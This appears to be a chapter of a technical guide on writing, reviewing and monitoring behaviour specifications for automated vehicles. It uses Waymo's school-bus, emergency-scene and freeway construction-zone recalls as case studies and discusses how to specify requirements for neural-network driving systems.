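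Checking for conflicts between rules reveals less once the developer has ranked the rules. Any ranking settles a conflict, even if it puts the wrong rule first, so a program would accept a rulebook that ranked punctuality above pedestrian safety. The reviewer should ask for a list of the conflicts that the ranking settles and check what the car does in each.

People affected by the car, such as wheelchair users, bus drivers and fire crews, should help lawyers and safety engineers judge whether its behaviour is right. It helps to show them only the scenario at first and ask what the car should do, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. If their answer differs from the specification, either the specification is wrong or its writers need to explain their choice.

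For coverage, Galbas and colleagues propose a method for describing everything relevant in the operational design domain, a formal proof that the resulting model is "sufficiently complete", and a check during validation that no unknown scenario appears. The proof applies to the model, so only the last step provides evidence about real streets, and that evidence is limited. If 3,000 hours of new recordings contain no unknown scenario, the developer can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur less than once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day could still meet up to 20 of them daily. The figure also assumes that the recordings resemble the roads on which the fleet will drive.

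A reviewer with little time can start with the following signs of trouble. The examples are illustrative.

| Sign | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement without a source | "The car moves out of the way of buses" | The law, survey or decision behind it, and its exceptions |
| A threshold without a reason | The car waits 8 s at a crossing | Observations of how long people take to set off |
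| A scenario with no permitted manoeuvre | The fire engine at the red light | The least harmful option, and who approved it |
| An assumption that nobody monitors | Adults away from the markings wait for the car | An indicator, a trigger and a person responsible |

### Testing an assumption with field data

Nolte and colleagues consider monitoring in service necessary because developers cannot foresee every situation. If evidence shows that a wrong development decision has made the car riskier than the developer estimated, the developer must reassess the risk and update the system. In severe cases, they expect a company with a good safety culture to ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

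For each recorded assumption, the developer needs an indicator, something the fleet or an outsider can count. Suppose one assumption is that at most one in 1,000 adults who stand 5 to 15 m from a crossing's markings will step out in front of the car. If the fleet passes 2,000 such people a week, at most about two should step out each week. The developer also sets a trigger, the count at which somebody has to act.

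With a trigger of six events in one week, chance will cause a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. If people step out three times as often as assumed, the trigger has a 55% chance of going off in any one week and about an 80% chance within two weeks. A trigger of four would catch the problem sooner, but would cause a false alarm about every seven weeks. Where a mistake could kill a child, waiting for a pattern is hard to defend, and a single confirmed event should be enough to start a review.

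The indicator should not depend entirely on the car's own perception. If the software doesn't recognise a school bus, its log may not record one. Cameras on the bus, police citations and complaints from residents can reveal such failures.

When an indicator triggers a review, the team looks for the cause, corrects the specification or the system, and repeats the tests traced to the changed requirement. It should also repeat a broad sample of other tests, since a change can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. The team then uses the same indicator to check whether the correction works in traffic.

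In the meantime, the developer has to decide whether the fleet may keep driving. Often the fleet can continue if the developer excludes the conditions in which the problem occurs. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while the full remedy was still in development. If the developer cannot tell which conditions cause a dangerous failure, or cannot reliably exclude them, it should stop the fleet.

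### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too soon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that changes how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the rollout follows in mid-September. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then drives on before the bus has retracted its stop arm. |
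| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports about a similar incident. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a correction outside the normal schedule. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles. |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a school bus that is loading children. |
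| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall remedy was adequate. |

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software might classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on to clear the path. The feature was older than the August release, but the new predictions led the software to classify cars this way at school buses. With the correction, clearing the path no longer takes priority over staying stopped.

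This points mainly to a wrong specification. The cars had slowed or stopped for the bus, then put a lower duty ahead of a higher one. The prediction was probably wrong too, since a bus with its stop arm out is not usually trying to get past. But a sound order of priorities would have kept the cars stationary despite that error. Waymo has not published its written specification, so the document may instead have had the right order and the software did not follow it.

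A reviewer might have found the conflict on paper by asking what happens when a school bus is both a vehicle to stop for and a vehicle to make way for. The case also shows why developers should repeat a wide range of tests after a change, because a team that changed only the predictions and retested only those could easily have missed the effect on school buses.

Waymo's field monitoring found the event of 22 September, but the company identified the behaviour only in October, after such events became more frequent. It knew of 12 resulting citations, all issued between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. If Waymo had restricted its vehicles near school buses after the first event, it might have avoided all 12 citations. This judgement is partly hindsight, because one early start isn't enough to identify the cause.

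The local counts are higher because they are not limited to citations that Waymo linked to this cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car drove on while a student was crossing. According to CBT News, the Austin district counted five violations in November 2025 and another on 1 December, despite the updates.

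The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its recent corrections were sufficient.

The incident in January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were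 still out.

The remote assistant made the mistake, but the specification may also have been at fault. It has to state how the car responds to a remote answer, and here one wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. A stricter requirement could keep the car stationary until its own sensors confirmed that the signals were off, or until a second person had checked the video. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, but that seems a minor drawback. It is unclear whether the car's perception was also inadequate, because the report doesn't explain why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in daylight.

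Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so replacing robotaxis with human drivers would not have made the children safe. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Still, the company could easily have avoided school routes for a few hours a day, and the January incident suggests that the district was right to ask for this.

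NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the correction. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and has not found that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Until NHTSA determines the causes, nobody outside the company can tell whether the later incidents came from another gap in the specification, poor perception or more mistakes by remote staff.

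### Emergency crews

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases" and called developers to meetings by the end of the month. It named no company and gave no count, without which readers cannot tell from the letter how common the problem was or whether it was getting worse.

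In March, a driverless car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In late May, a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to local media cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which in ISO 21448 covers both specification and performance insufficiencies, and the examples seem to include both. A car that fails to recognise flares probably has a perception problem, unless its developer never required it to respond to them. But WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026) quotes San Francisco's fire chief saying of Waymo's cars, "Their default is to freeze." If a car's specification requires it to stop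 whenever it is unsure, the obstruction is a specification insufficiency. The specification has to state where an uncertain car may stop and how a firefighter can get it moved.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because of a related problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November. From the public description, the cause might have been a missing rule about how long an instruction remains valid when the car can't see the officer, or the rule might have existed and the software lost track of the officer.

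### Closed freeway lanes

Problems in freeway construction zones were also among the reasons for NHTSA's July 2026 rulemaking plan, according to Claims Journal. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026).

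Waymo first limited freeway driving in Phoenix, then suspended it everywhere on 19 May, and decided on 8 June to issue a recall (The American Bazaar, 2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company released another update on 6 November and that three cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The new recall affected 4,488 vehicles, according to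 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo gave two possible causes for the spring incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would suggest a specification insufficiency and the second a performance insufficiency, but "and/or" does not show how many incidents had each cause. The flooded lanes are a clearer case because the car could detect the hazard and still not stop.

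If the priorities are wrong, the team can reorder them and rerun the scenarios, but that won't help if the car doesn't recognise cones at night. The problem recurred after two updates, which suggests that Waymo had not found every cause or had tested its corrections on too few kinds of closure. Halting freeway trips was therefore sensible, even though nobody had been hurt.

### Specifications for systems that learn to drive

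In many automated vehicles, neural networks recognise objects or predict what people will do, and in some a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Developers train such a network on examples of driving, and its behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, which number up to trillions in the largest models. No line of code contains the rule about school buses, so writing the rule down may seem pointless.

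Salem and colleagues treat a behaviour specification as a document for developing the car, not as the program that drives it. The car has the same duty when a school bus has its stop arm out, however it makes its decisions, and the written requirement remains useful.

The requirement helps the developer choose training data. For the Austin street, the developer would need examples of buses seen from the opposite direction, across several lanes, with and without flashing lights. The requirement also helps to identify bad examples. A network trained to imitate the drivers in the January incident would learn to pass the bus, so the developer has to remove or relabel such recordings.

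The specification also defines the tests. A tester can check whether the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm, without understanding the car's neural network. The developer should repeat these tests after every round of training, because training on construction zones, for example, can change parameters that also affect how the car behaves around school buses.

The specification supports monitoring, because a separate program can compare recorded drives with the written rule and flag each car that moves off too early. Without a rule, a monitor can still detect unusual driving, but it may miss illegal driving that is common.

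Nolte and colleagues argue that researchers and standards separate "AI-related" safety problems too sharply from others. They respond to Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the traditional process that pairs each design stage with a testing stage. In their view, the open world already causes much of this trouble, because developers of any ADS have to specify behaviour for situations they cannot fully foresee. They recommend that developers of every ADS analyse the environment and the expected behaviour, document their assumptions, and keep checking and updating them. Problems such as unrepresentative training data, or a network whose output changes sharply when the image changes slightly, need additional methods.

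The school-bus recall supports this view. Engineers can rank two duties in the wrong order in any kind of software, and a more accurate network would not by itself have corrected the ranking.

But a requirement is much harder to trace into a trained network than into a hand-written rule. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, assumes developers have already written requirements for the whole vehicle but does not connect these with measures of a network's performance. Their suggestions for closing this gap are high-level, and they say researchers still need to refine and validate them.

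Suppose a network recognises a school bus's extended stop arm in 99% of camera images. The car takes ten images a second and the bus stands for 30 s, which makes 300 images. If the car moves off after a single miss, and the misses are independent, it will drive on too early at about 95% of buses. If it moves off only after ten misses in a row, it will almost never do so. The same recognition rate can therefore lead the car to break the law at nearly every bus or at almost none, depending on how many misses it requires before moving off. In reality the misses are not independent, because low sun can hide the arm for several seconds, so a car that waits for ten misses could still fail much more often than the calculation suggests.

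Correcting a learned system is also less direct. Waymo could describe its correction as a change in what takes priority. A developer using a single network that turns images into steering might find no such priority to change. It would have to add examples or change the training objective, retrain the network, and test whether the new behaviour appeared without making other behaviour worse. The developer can still trace the requirement to the data it selected and the tests it ran, but cannot point to the part of the network that implements it.

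A rule check outside the network, like the one in *SanDRA*, restores some of this control because engineers can read the rule and trace it to the law. The check could keep the car stopped while a bus's stop arm is out. But it depends on the arm being detected, and if detection relies on the same network that missed the bus, the check will allow the car to move.
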